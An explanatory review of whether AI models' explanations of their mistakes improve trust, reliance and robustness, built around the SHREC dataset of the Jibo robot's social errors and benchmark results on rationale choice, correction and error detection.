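# Whether explanations from AI models improve trust and robustness, and whether models can diagnose their own errors

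## What does it mean for an AI system to explain or diagnose a mistake?

Many robots and AI assistants can now produce a sentence or two about what went wrong when they make a mistake. Researchers hope this ability will help systems fail less often or recover sooner, and help users judge when to rely on them. How justified that hope is depends largely on what "explain" means, because the word covers several abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

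A small example of a mistake comes from *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of filmed conversations between people and Jibo, a tabletop robot that talks but cannot move around. In one film, Jibo asks a participant whether they are ready, and the participant walks out of the room. Jibo then says it is time to proceed with the face recognition and continues, even though nobody is there.

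The film's annotators marked this as a *social error*, meaning behaviour by a robot or assistant that departs from what the user expects of a socially competent partner. Such an error can occur without any part of the robot breaking, and whether one occurred is partly a matter of judgement, since expectations differ between people and cultures. The annotators also wrote a *rationale*, a statement in words of why something was an error (or, in other settings, of why a system gave the answer it did). Their rationale was that the robot had not acknowledged the participant's departure, and they added that it should have waited for the participant to come back.

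### Five abilities

To handle this episode as an attentive person would, a system would first have to decide whether something had gone wrong. This yes-or-no decision is called *detection*. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017), a manual for software that monitors machinery for faults, defines fault detection the same way and describes finding where the fault lies as significantly more difficult. A robot might detect at the end of a session that the face recognition never took place, without having any information about when the trouble began.

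*Localisation* means saying where in an answer or a course of action the error lies. In Jibo's case, the error begins when the robot talks as if the participant were still there. It would be easy to point instead to the moment when the participant left, but that was not an error, because people are free to leave.

The annotators' rationale explains why Jibo's behaviour was wrong, but not what caused it. The camera may have stopped detecting the participant, or the software may have had no step for an absent user and moved on after a silence. An engineer needs to know which of these happened to repair the robot, and the film alone may not show it.

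*Correction* means replacing a wrong answer or action with the right one. It does not require identifying the cause of the error. A robot with a fixed rule to stop talking whenever no face is in view would have behaved well here without any account of what it had been doing wrong. A model could also name the cause and then propose something useless, such as asking the absent participant the question again.

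The last ability is telling the user about the mistake. In another of the SHREC films, a participant is plainly annoyed by the robot's mistakes, and Jibo advises the participant to stay positive without mentioning them. The annotators thought it should have apologised. A system can also tell the user about a mistake without having any of the other four abilities. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021), volunteers played a shooting game with advice from a virtual robot. At one point the robot failed to detect an approaching enemy, and it then gave some of the players an explanation. A member of the research team was operating the robot from the next room, and players were randomly assigned to hear the explanation or not, so the robot gave it without having diagnosed anything.

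Researchers who test models on robot-arm failures assess most of these abilities separately. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divide failure diagnosis into five judgements about a video: whether the robot completed its task, which frame shows the failure coming, in which part of the task it began, what type of failure it was (a gripper that did not close properly, for instance), and what the root cause was. They put advice on how to avoid or undo the failure in a separate category. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures in automated chemistry laboratories, likewise scores failure detection, localisation in time, classification and correction separately. Both are used to test *vision-language models*, which take images or video as well as text.

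*RoboFAC* (2025), another framework for analysing robot failures, has one list of questions about where an arm failed and another about why. The questions in both lists assume that a failure occurred. This changes the task, because a model that is told there was an error only has to find an explanation that fits. A stricter definition of *diagnosis* is therefore useful, in which a system must detect the error, locate it and identify the right cause without being told that there is an error. Zeng and colleagues' definition comes close to this, since it starts with whether the task succeeded. Lee and colleagues use the word more loosely. They describe their rationale and correction tasks as probing a model's ability to diagnose an interaction, although the prompt for each task states that the interaction contains an error.

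### Trust, reliance and why more is not always better

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty. Kox and colleagues define it more fully as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable and act on the system's recommendations, expecting it to help towards a common goal. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what the person does with the system's output, such as accepting or rejecting its answer. The two can diverge. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to use a system they trust little, or may trust a system greatly mainly because it agrees with them.

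Neither a high trust score nor a high rate of acceptance shows that a person is using a system well. For that one has to know whether the answers were right. *Appropriate reliance*, on a common definition that Fok and Weld (2023) discuss in *In Search of Verifiability*, means agreeing with the system when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. There are four possible cases:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
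| --- | --- | --- |
| System is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose that an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 of them right. A cautious user accepts 70 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. That is 82 good decisions, made up of 70 acceptances and 12 rejections. Now the assistant begins to add fluent explanations, the user's trust rises, and the user accepts everything. The number of good decisions falls to 80, and 20 errors get through where 8 did before. A questionnaire would record an improvement. (Had the assistant been right 95 times out of 100, accepting everything would have been a fairly good policy, so greater trust is not always worse either.)

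Much of the literature uses the term *calibrated trust*, which Kox and colleagues define as a balance between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. Overtrust means trusting the system more than it deserves, and undertrust means trusting it less. This general calibration is of limited help with individual answers. A user who correctly believes that the assistant is right four times in five still does not know which answers are wrong. To improve reliance, explanations have to help the user identify them.

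A weakness of the table is that it records appropriate reliance when a user has already reached the right answer and the assistant then gives the same one, even though the assistant may have changed nothing. Some researchers therefore ask people to answer first, show them the assistant's answer, and let them revise. They can then count how often people switch to the assistant's answer, a measure that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists as the "switch fraction". This measure doesn't show whether the switches were correct. In a stricter approach, researchers take the cases where the user's first answer and the assistant's advice differ, and check whether users who started out wrong switched to right advice and whether users who started out right kept their answer when the advice was wrong. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten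 used the simple table and ten used this stricter approach. Results from the two are not directly comparable.

*Trust repair* is an attempt to restore trust after something has gone wrong, for example by apology, explanation, promise or denial. Kox and colleagues list six parts that an apology can have, drawn from research on relations between people: regret, an explanation of the failure, an admission of responsibility, an offer to put things right, a promise that it will not happen again, and a request for forgiveness. A robot that explains itself in this way is addressing someone who already knows that it failed, whereas someone who reads an assistant's explanation of an answer usually does not yet know whether the answer is right. Success in restoring trust after a known failure is therefore not evidence that explanations help people catch errors.

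### Convincing explanations and true ones

If Jibo had told the returning participant that it carried on because it had not seen them leave, most people would have found this reasonable. But the explanation would have been false if the software had actually moved on after a fixed silence. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausible* explanations, which people find convincing, from *faithful* ones, which report what actually produced the model's output.

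Plausibility and faithfulness can occur separately. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues note in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a model can give a wrong answer with a faithful account of the bad reasoning behind it, and that a convincing account can leave out what really influenced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge mistakes for the model's actual reasoning.

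Reading an explanation carefully does not reveal whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An unfaithful explanation can also help people make better decisions by improving their reliance on the model. They illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would find the explanations of right outputs more convincing and would make better decisions as a result, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system produced its outputs. Similarly, a perfectly faithful explanation might leave reliance unchanged if users could not understand it.

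Many language models also write a *reasoning trace*, the text that a model produces while working towards an answer. Although the trace precedes the answer, it may not accurately record how the model reached it. Herrewijnen and colleagues count such intermediate reasoning among the explanations that models give of themselves, and they regard the faithfulness of all these explanations as an open question.

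Faithfulness in this sense matters when a model explains its own output. When a model explains an error Jibo made in a video, the explanation only has to be right about Jibo. Lee and colleagues judge this by how well the explanation agrees with rationales that human annotators wrote.

### Two meanings of robustness

"Robustness" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it commonly refers to *model robustness*, which is how well a model keeps its accuracy when inputs change or when spurious correlations stop holding. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. For example, if most of the failed conversations in a training set were filmed in one student dormitory, a model could learn to recognise the room. It would seem good at recognising failure until someone tested it on films from elsewhere.

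In robotics, "robustness" often includes *recovery* too, which means getting a task back on course after a failure, whether by the robot, the user, or both. Zeng and colleagues argue that because robots in the real world meet scenes unlike their training data and fail, they must be able to diagnose failures and recover from them to be robust. The argument is sensible, but handling unfamiliar scenes and recovering from failures need separate evidence. One robot might work accurately in unfamiliar kitchens but be unable to continue after dropping a cup, while another might drop cups often but always pick them up.

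### The claim

Lee and colleagues call it "well-known" that a model or robot becomes more robust and more trustworthy if it can give rationales and supply the correct action. They offer this as a reason for including rationale and correction tasks in their benchmark, but the benchmark does not test the claim. *I-FailSense* (2025), a paper on detecting robot failures, similarly states that earlier research showed transparent explanation of failures to be critical for trust in collaborative settings.

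For robustness, Lee and colleagues cite *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) and *Explanation-Based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023). Both titles are about model robustness, with no mention of recovery, robots or supplying correct actions.

For trustworthiness, they cite three studies: the shooting-game experiment by Kox and colleagues; Javaid and Estivill-Castro (2021), *Explanations from a Robotic Partner Build Trust on the Robot's Decisions...*; and Esterwood and Robert (2025), *Repairing Trust in Robots?*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier experiments. All three are about the user's attitude of trust rather than trustworthiness, which is a property of the robot. A robot that gives a good explanation after a failure may be just as likely to fail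 again.

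## Can models pick the reason for a robot's social error?

Rationales presumably have to be right to make a robot more robust or more deserving of trust. One SHREC task measures how often models choose the right one. A model gets a short piece of conversation, is told that Jibo made a social error in it, and picks the reason from five options. The best score Lee and colleagues report is 55%, compared with 20% for guessing and 63% for human annotators. How good that result is depends on where the five options came from and who decided which one was right.

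### The films and their labels

SHREC contains 403 videos, totaling more than 3,500 minutes, from three earlier US studies. In one study, the robot Jibo ran on ChatGPT and traded personal stories with people as a companion. In another, it followed a hand-written script as a wellbeing coach for students in dormitories. The third study put a similar coach in people's homes.

Three undergraduate research assistants produced all 10,353 annotations, with two of them working independently on each film. They marked the start and end of every stretch in which Jibo made a social error or showed *social competence*, meaning it noticed a social cue and responded as the user would expect. They wrote a rationale for each stretch, and for each error they also wrote what Jibo should have done instead. Of the annotations, 56% describe competence.

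The idea of a social error goes back to *Social Errors in Human-Robot Interaction* (Tian and Oviatt, 2019), which distinguishes it from a *performance error*. A performance error, such as failing to register a spoken command in a noisy room, lowers the user's opinion of the robot's ability to do a task. A social error, such as interrupting someone at a bad moment, lowers the user's opinion of the robot's social skills and harms their relationship with it. The two can overlap. For example, a robot that repeatedly misses the same command may irritate the user so much that they give up on the conversation.

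Tian and Oviatt later developed this distinction into a taxonomy. Lee and colleagues drew on it for seven *social attributes*, the kinds of social skill that an error or a competent act involves. The annotators chose from these for every stretch they marked.

| Attribute | An error that the annotators marked |
| --- | --- |
| Emotions | A user says in a flat voice that things are "ok", and Jibo answers "sweet" |
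| Engagement | A user wanders out of view, and Jibo keeps talking without checking on them |
| Conversational mechanics | A user finishes her story, and Jibo waits in silence for more |
| Knowledge state | A user tells a long and personal story, and Jibo thanks him without mentioning anything he said |
| Intention | A user says they already know about character strengths, and Jibo explains them anyway |
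| Social context and relationships | Jibo fails to respond so often that the user starts leading the session |
| Social norms and routines | Jibo tells a user who is annoyed by its mistakes to stay positive |

The two annotators marked the same stretch in 85.1% of cases, and they agreed on the label in 91.3% of those. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76. These are good figures for such a subjective task, but not all of the agreement was independent, because the annotators met several times to discuss unclear cases and reviewed each other's work. In the companion study, each annotator made a second pass to judge whether the other's label was a possible interpretation, which is easier than arriving at the same label alone. Agreement in that study was 92.5%, compared with 78.1% in the wellbeing recordings that Lee and colleagues report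 separately. More reassuringly, an annotator who joined late and had only the written guidelines and some example films reached an agreement of 0.928 with the other two.

All of these figures concern the label, such as whether a stretch showed an error or competence. They do not measure whether two annotators would have given the same reason for an error.

### Picking a reason and a correction

Lee and colleagues built eight tasks from the annotations:

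| Task | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Error, competence or neither | Decide which of the three a segment shows |
| Error detection | Decide whether a segment contains a social error |
| Attribute identification | Name the attributes involved, knowing whether the segment shows an error or competence |
| Multiple attributes | Say whether more than one attribute is involved |
| Pre-condition | Read something Jibo said and pick, from five options, what the user had said before it |
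| Post-condition | Read something the user said and pick Jibo's reply from five options |
| Rationale | Pick the reason for a known error from five options |
| Correction | Pick what Jibo should have done, for a known error, from five options |

Each rationale question is about a segment that annotators marked as an error. The prompt describes Jibo's role in the study, supplies the transcript and states that Jibo's behaviour was an error. Models that accept images also get 15 frames spaced evenly through the segment, and models that accept video get the video. The model must choose among five reasons. One is the rationale an annotator wrote for this segment, and the other four are rationales annotators wrote for other segments with different attribute labels. The model answers in its own words, and a second language model converts the answer into an option number. The answer is correct if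 that number matches the rationale written for the segment.

The correction task has the same format, but the options are actions instead of reasons. In a sample question, a participant tells Jibo that it is facing the wrong way. Jibo asks whether the participant said they were ready, and then suggests continuing some other time. The model has to choose what Jibo should have done from five options, one of which is to continue where they had left off.

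For the rationale and correction tasks, Lee and colleagues drew three samples of about 70 segments and averaged the results. They tested 14 models in 18 configurations. The table shows some of the accuracies, with the standard deviation across the three samples after each "±".

| | Rationale | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, transcript only | 0.36 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
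| GPT-4o with images | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.39 ± 0.08 |
| GPT-4o with images, reasoning step by step | 0.40 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.05 |
| o1 | 0.44 ± 0.10 | 0.40 ± 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.08 |
| GPT-4o with images and worked examples | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.48 ± 0.07 |
| Human annotators | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Two small open models, PaliGemma and LLaVA-NeXT, scored below 0.10 on both tasks. Scores that far below chance probably mean the models often failed to give a usable answer.

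The better models clearly do more than guess. On both tasks, GPT-4o with worked examples scores about four-fifths of the way from chance to the human score. The order of the best models is much less certain. With about 210 questions, an accuracy of 0.55 has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way, so GPT-4o's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily be luck. Even the human lead over GPT-4o is uncertain, because the human scores also have a margin of error, which Lee and colleagues do not report.

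### What a right choice shows

The wrong options describe other conversations, so a model can sometimes eliminate them without judging Jibo's behaviour. In the sample correction question, one option is that Jibo should have understood that "I'm finished" means the user is ready, but nobody in the transcript says "I'm finished". Another is that Jibo should have helped the user log his mood, which is unrelated to this exchange. A third is that Jibo should have skipped the session because it remembered doing it before, but nothing in the transcript suggests a repeat. The two remaining options are that Jibo should have carried on where they left off and that it should have replied to the participant. A solver that always eliminated three options this way and guessed at random between the other two would score 50%, close to the best model's result on both tasks.

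Models probably can't pick the right rationale by topic on every question. Many rationales are too general, since a comment such as "the robot did not respond to the user" could apply to dozens of films. The topic often does reveal the answer in the pre-condition and post-condition tasks, which also have five options. In the sample pre-condition question, Jibo's line is about taking a walk, and only one of the five user turns mentions one. GPT-4o scored 0.66 and 0.67 on those tasks from the transcript alone, far above its 0.36 on rationales. A simple control would test how much the options reveal by giving the model the five reasons without the conversation and checking whether it still beats the 20% expected from guessing. Lee and colleagues do not report such a control, though they acknowledge that some wrong rationales may differ so much from the right one that the choice is easier than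 intended.

They also acknowledge the opposite problem, that more than one option may be right. One of their sample prompts asks for the reason behind a case of competence, in which Jibo praises a participant's efforts, ends the session and thanks the participant for sharing personal stories. One option is that Jibo responded in an encouraging way, and another is that it expressed gratitude for the sharing. Both are true, so a model that understood the conversation could still be marked wrong for not choosing the option the annotator preferred.

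This seems to happen often. People who saw the same segments and options agreed with the original annotator's reason only 63% of the time, and with the original correction only 54% of the time. Some of their misses may be due to carelessness. But if careful readers can reasonably disagree about why something was rude, then accuracy on this task partly measures how well a model predicts the opinions of three American students. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn these annotators' boundaries instead of broader social rules, and that conversational norms vary across cultures and among neurodivergent people.

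Because each wrong reason is chosen to have different attribute labels from the right one, the wrong reasons most similar to it also tend to be missing from the options. For example, if Jibo answers a question before the user has finished asking it, a model that understands the episode should be able to reject the claim that Jibo answered too late. But both reasons are about conversational mechanics, so they are unlikely to appear together as options.

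The input also captures timing poorly. Conversational mechanics, which covers interruptions, delays and turn-taking, is the most common attribute in the dataset. The segment in which a user finished her story while Jibo waited in silence lasts 23 seconds, so fifteen frames give about one every second and a half, and the transcripts in the sample prompts do not show how long anyone paused. Lee and colleagues have released frames at one per second, which they say can miss short pauses, overlapping speech and shifts of gaze. Adding images raised GPT-4o's scores by only three points on rationales and one on corrections, perhaps because most of the errors are verbal. The annotators relied on what was said for 79% of the rationale questions and 92% of the correction questions, so these tasks mostly test how well a model reads a transcript.

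The right rationale does not show what went wrong inside the robot, as with the participant who walked out on Jibo. Tian and Oviatt note that a social error may come from a technical failure, such as a delayed response, or from a poorly designed rule, such as one that ignores differences between people. They study how these errors affect users and do not examine the causes.

### Why worked examples helped

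The largest improvement came from showing GPT-4o some solved questions before the real one, a method called *few-shot prompting*. Its accuracy rose from 0.39 to 0.55 on rationales and from 0.39 to 0.48 on corrections. Asking it to reason step by step raised each score by only 0.01.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the examples showed GPT-4o which cues and conversational moves the annotators tended to treat as competent or as violations. This fits the results well. If the main difficulty had been working out what happened in the conversation, step-by-step reasoning would probably have helped more than it did. But a few solved questions would show the model which kind of reason the annotators preferred, if its difficulty was choosing among several that seemed acceptable. The examples might also have taught GPT-4o something simpler, such as the annotators' writing style. Testing it with examples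 from one group of annotators and questions from another would help to separate these explanations.

A team that deploys a social robot could write down a few dozen of its own judgements and give them to the model as examples, which might help the model match the team's standards more closely. But the model would be learning local expectations, so the team would have to collect new examples for users with different expectations.

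The examples also improved GPT-4o's attribute identification, in which the model is told whether the segment shows an error or competence and must name the attributes involved. Lee and colleagues score this task in three ways. An exact match requires the complete set of attributes, and no configuration achieved one more than 4% of the time, compared with 24% for humans. F1 combines the share of true attributes a model names with the share of its answers that are right. Examples raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.45 for GPT-4o with images, while humans scored 0.67. A partial match requires only one correct attribute, and GPT-4o with examples scored 0.82 on this measure, compared with 0.76 for humans.

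The partial match doesn't show that GPT-4o recognises social attributes better than people do, because conversational mechanics applies to 70% of the segments in this task. A program that always gave that answer would score 0.70, which is more than most of the configurations scored. The exact match is too strict. Segments on which the annotators agreed have 2.6 attributes on average, but the sample prompt asks which attribute the segment is "most related to", so a model that takes this literally will name one and fail. F1 is the most informative of the three measures, and it shows a considerable gap between the best model and people.

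### Stories, breakdowns and users' faces

Psychologists have long tested whether people can spot a social error without first being told that there is one. The test uses stories about a *faux pas*, a remark that the speaker makes without considering that the listener might not want to hear it. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) gives the example of a guest who tells their hosts that they like all cakes except apple pie, unaware that the hosts have just made one. After each story, the test asks whether someone said something they should not have said, and what it was. It also checks that the person followed the story and asks whether the speaker knew or remembered the fact that made the remark hurtful. This last question comes close to asking for a reason, because the speaker's ignorance makes the remark a faux pas rather than an insult.

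Language models have had mixed results on such tests. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 equalled or beat humans on most tasks about other people's beliefs and intentions, but did significantly worse than humans at identifying faux pas. *ToMBench* (2024), a benchmark of eight such tasks, reports relatively high model accuracy on its faux pas task and attributes this partly to the kinds of question it includes. The results evidently depend a good deal on how test-makers phrase and score the questions. The stories are also easier than the Jibo films, because the writer of a faux pas story has to mention details like the apple pie, whereas someone watching Jibo has to work out which of many details matter.

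*Dialogue breakdown detection* uses real conversations with chatbots and other dialogue systems. *ChatChecker* (2025) defines a breakdown as a point where a conversation becomes difficult to continue smoothly. The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, which supplies much of the data for this work, has three labels: breakdown, possible breakdown and no breakdown. *ChatChecker* cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4 was competitive at this task. To reduce computation, *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) has a small language model monitor the conversation and call on a larger one only when necessary. It claims the best results yet on the challenge. But a social error need not cause a breakdown. When Jibo tells an annoyed user to stay positive, the user becomes more annoyed but can easily continue the conversation.

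Another approach is to watch the user instead of the robot. Tian and Oviatt describe a study by Giuliani and colleagues, who found that people behave differently when a robot violates a social norm than when it has a technical failure. If so, a robot might learn about its errors from people's faces and voices. The ERR@HRI competitions test this idea. In the first, held in 2024, teams had to use recordings of 23 people with a robotic wellbeing coach to detect the robot's mistakes, the user's awkwardness and ruptures in the interaction.

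For the second edition, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, collected about 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both of which ran on language models. They counted errors in two ways. An error from the system's perspective was a noticeable departure from how the designers meant the robot to behave, and there were 414 of these. An error from the user's perspective was a moment when the user broke in to correct a mismatch with what they expected, and there were 224. The counts can differ greatly. In discussions with the social robot, the coders marked 85 errors of the system kind and 82 of the user kind, while for the voice assistant the numbers were 88 and 27. (The topics and participants were also different, so the type of device may not be the reason.)

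Jibo's talk to an empty room would be hard to classify in this scheme. If Jibo was scripted to move on after a silence, it did what its designers intended, and no user was there to interrupt it. Neither count would then include the episode, although SHREC's annotators readily saw an error.

Detecting errors from people's reactions has also proved difficult. Cao and colleagues trained a standard classifier on features of users' faces, head movements, voices and words as a baseline for the competing teams. It found 40% of the system errors and raised 163 false alarms in 20 test sessions, or about eight per session. It found 29% of the user errors, with 97 false alarms. It classified 83% of short windows of system-error data correctly, but a classifier that never reported an error would have been right about 89% of the time, because only about 11% of the windows contained one. Two teams beat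 the baseline on each task. One obstacle is that users did not react to every error.

The third edition used webcam videos of people watching robots and other people fail. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026), in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, asked teams to tell from a viewer's face whether the viewer was watching a failure or an uneventful clip. Their baseline did barely better than chance, mainly because it labelled almost everything a failure. In a separate task, viewers watched a clip that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well, and teams had to infer the prediction from the viewer's face. The baseline was again only slightly better than chance. Three teams submitted valid entries, and each beat a baseline in at least one task, but Parreira and colleagues do not give the teams' scores.

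A robot can detect from a user's frown that something is wrong without learning what. The ERR@HRI tasks therefore complement SHREC's rationale task, in which the model is told that there was an error and only has to explain it. A robot that relied on both would have to work out which moment in the conversation the user was reacting to before looking for a reason, and neither benchmark tests that step.

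There appear to be no SHREC results for models released in 2026. Lee and colleagues presented the dataset at a robotics conference in July 2026, but the newest model in their tables is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Faux pas research has also been slow to test newer models. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and *Towards an Extensible Benchmark for Spoken Dialogue with Social Robots* (2026) proposes a new benchmark, but evaluations have not begun. Language models have improved quickly, so current systems can probably score above 55% on the rationale task. Lee and colleagues have kept about 40 films private, which they could use to test newer models on material that cannot have been in the training data. They would still need the control without the conversation to tell how much of a higher score came from understanding Jibo's mistake.

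## Does a model that can give the reason for an error also notice the error?

In SHREC's rationale task, the prompt stated that the robot had made a mistake, and the model only had to choose a reason. A robot in a real conversation doesn't get that help. In another task, Lee and colleagues gave the same models a segment of conversation with Jibo and asked whether it contained a social error. The best of the 18 configurations, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was right 55% of the time. Fifteen others scored between 48% and 52%, and two scored 40%. People scored 77%.

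### What a score of 50% means here

Lee and colleagues do not report what share of the segments in this task showed an error. In a closely related task, where the options were error, competence and neither, half of the roughly 600 segments did. If the yes-or-no task had a similar share, a program that always answered "no error" would score about 50%.

A program that always answers "no error" is right half the time, so it has the same accuracy as a coin toss. Lee and colleagues also report *macro-F1*, which does distinguish the two. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the answer "error" and one for "no error". The program identifies every error-free segment, but only half of its answers are correct, so its F1 for "no error" is 0.67. Its F1 for "error" is 0, which makes its macro-F1 0.33. A coin toss would get 0.50.

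Many of the models seem to have mostly repeated one answer rather than guessing evenly between the two. LLaVA-NeXT and MiniCPM-V, another small open model, had a macro-F1 of 0.34. The reasoning model o1 had a macro-F1 of 0.41 and an accuracy of 0.50, which is what a model would get on a balanced set if it gave the same answer for about nine segments in ten, regardless of which ones were errors. Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a macro-F1 of 0.52, clearly used both answers, but its accuracy could still be luck. If 18 configurations all guessed on 600 segments, the best of them would typically score about 54%.

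Results on the three-way task suggest that the models usually answered that nothing had gone wrong. Half the segments had errors, so always answering "error" would have scored 50%, but no model scored above 32%. o1 scored 24%, so it caught at most 48% of the errors. Models did best on errors of social context and relationships, and badly on social norms and on conversational mechanics, the most common attribute in the dataset.

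### Noticing and explaining side by side

The table puts each configuration's detection scores next to its accuracy at choosing reasons.

| | Detection accuracy | Detection macro-F1 | Rationale accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer every time | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, images and worked examples | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| o1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
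| GPT-4o, images, step by step | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, images | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o, transcript only | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
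| GPT-4o mini, transcript only | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini, images | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| PaliGemma | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Human annotators | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

A model's accuracy in choosing reasons did not appear to predict whether it would notice an error. Across all 18 configurations, rationale accuracy ranged from 0.06 to 0.55, while detection hardly varied. The correlation between the two is about −0.4, but this is entirely due to two configurations that were the best at choosing reasons and the worst at noticing errors. Without them, the correlation is about +0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points, so the results don't show that one skill harms the other.

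Human annotators do equally well at detecting errors and giving the reasons for them. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, they score 0.54 on both tasks, while o1 scores 0.30 on giving reasons and 0 on detection.

This comparison combines results from different tables. Lee and colleagues do not make it themselves, and it has several weaknesses. The two tasks used separate samples of segments and offered different numbers of options. Nobody checked whether a model missed the same errors it could explain. Checking this would require showing a model each segment twice, first asking whether anything went wrong and later saying that something did and asking why. The mix of segments is also uncertain. On a perfectly balanced set, 77% accuracy would imply a macro-F1 of at least 0.76, but the human macro-F1 is 0.71.

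The two scores of 0.40 are also odd because 40% on 600 balanced segments is too low to be bad luck. Reversing every answer would have scored 60%. The prompt may have pushed these models towards the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues' sample prompt offers a choice between "Social Error" and "None", and defines "None" as a segment with neither an error nor competence, so a segment in which Jibo does well fits neither option. Such segments made up 29.5% of the three-way set, and a model that got all of them wrong for this reason and guessed on the rest would score about 35%. Answers that the second language model could not convert into an option would also lower the score.

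There is also a hint that GPT-4o is better at this than its score of 0.26 in the main test suggests. Lee and colleagues reran the three-way task on ten balanced sets of 15 segments to check whether disguising participants' faces affected results. GPT-4o scored 0.46 on the unaltered videos, where guessing would give 0.33.

### What weak detection does to explanations

Suppose that a robot's software reviews 100 segments of conversation, 20 of which contain an error, and that it correctly classifies 60% of the segments with errors and 60% of those without. It flags 12 of the errors and misses 8, and it also flags 32 of the 80 segments without errors. If it gives the right reason for 55% of the real errors it flags, about 7 of its 44 explanations are correct. Another 5 give the wrong reason for a real error, and the other 32 describe errors that did not occur.

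Better reasons would not help much, because even with a perfect reason for every real error, only 12 of the 44 explanations would be correct. If the software instead gave reasons no better than it does now but correctly judged 90% of errors and 90% of sound segments, it would flag 18 errors and 8 sound segments, and about 10 of its 26 explanations would be correct.

The share of correct explanations falls as errors become rarer. With 5 errors in 100 segments, the original 60% detector would flag 3 errors and 38 sound segments, so about 2 of its 41 explanations would be correct. A detector that flags fewer segments does no better unless it flags the right ones. If it flagged a random tenth of the original 100 segments, it would catch 2 errors and miss 18, and about 1 of its 10 explanations would be correct.

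The example assumes that a model explains the errors it notices no better than the ones it misses. That is probably too pessimistic, since an obvious error should be easier both to notice and to explain. Even so, the false alarms alone would outnumber the correct explanations.

### Finding mistakes in written reasoning

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because the correctness of a step does not depend on what a user expects of a robot. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, and a model must identify the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct. Only the earliest error counts, because a later step can follow validly from a false premise, and people may disagree about whether such a step is wrong.

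The scoring penalizes false alarms. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes the score as the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on correct solutions. This is also called F1, but it is stricter than SHREC's macro-F1. A model that declares every solution correct gets 0, and so does a model that reports an error in every solution. A model that accepts 90% of the correct solutions but locates the error in only 30% of the flawed ones gets 0.45, although the plain average is 0.60.

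A model that finds fault with correct solutions can still score well on a test that contains only wrong ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured how often three models recognised their own wrong solutions as wrong, but gave them no correct solutions to judge, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect detection rate. The same limitation applies to any report that a model "found" most of the errors in a set of known failures.

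Early results on ProcessBench depended heavily on the kind of model. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 3,400 cases, mostly at competition or Olympiad level. Process reward models, which are trained specifically to score the steps of a solution, generally did poorly on problems harder than those in standard datasets. They often did worse than general language models that were only prompted to criticise each step. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, did about as well as GPT-4o but worse than o1-mini, OpenAI's specialised reasoning model.

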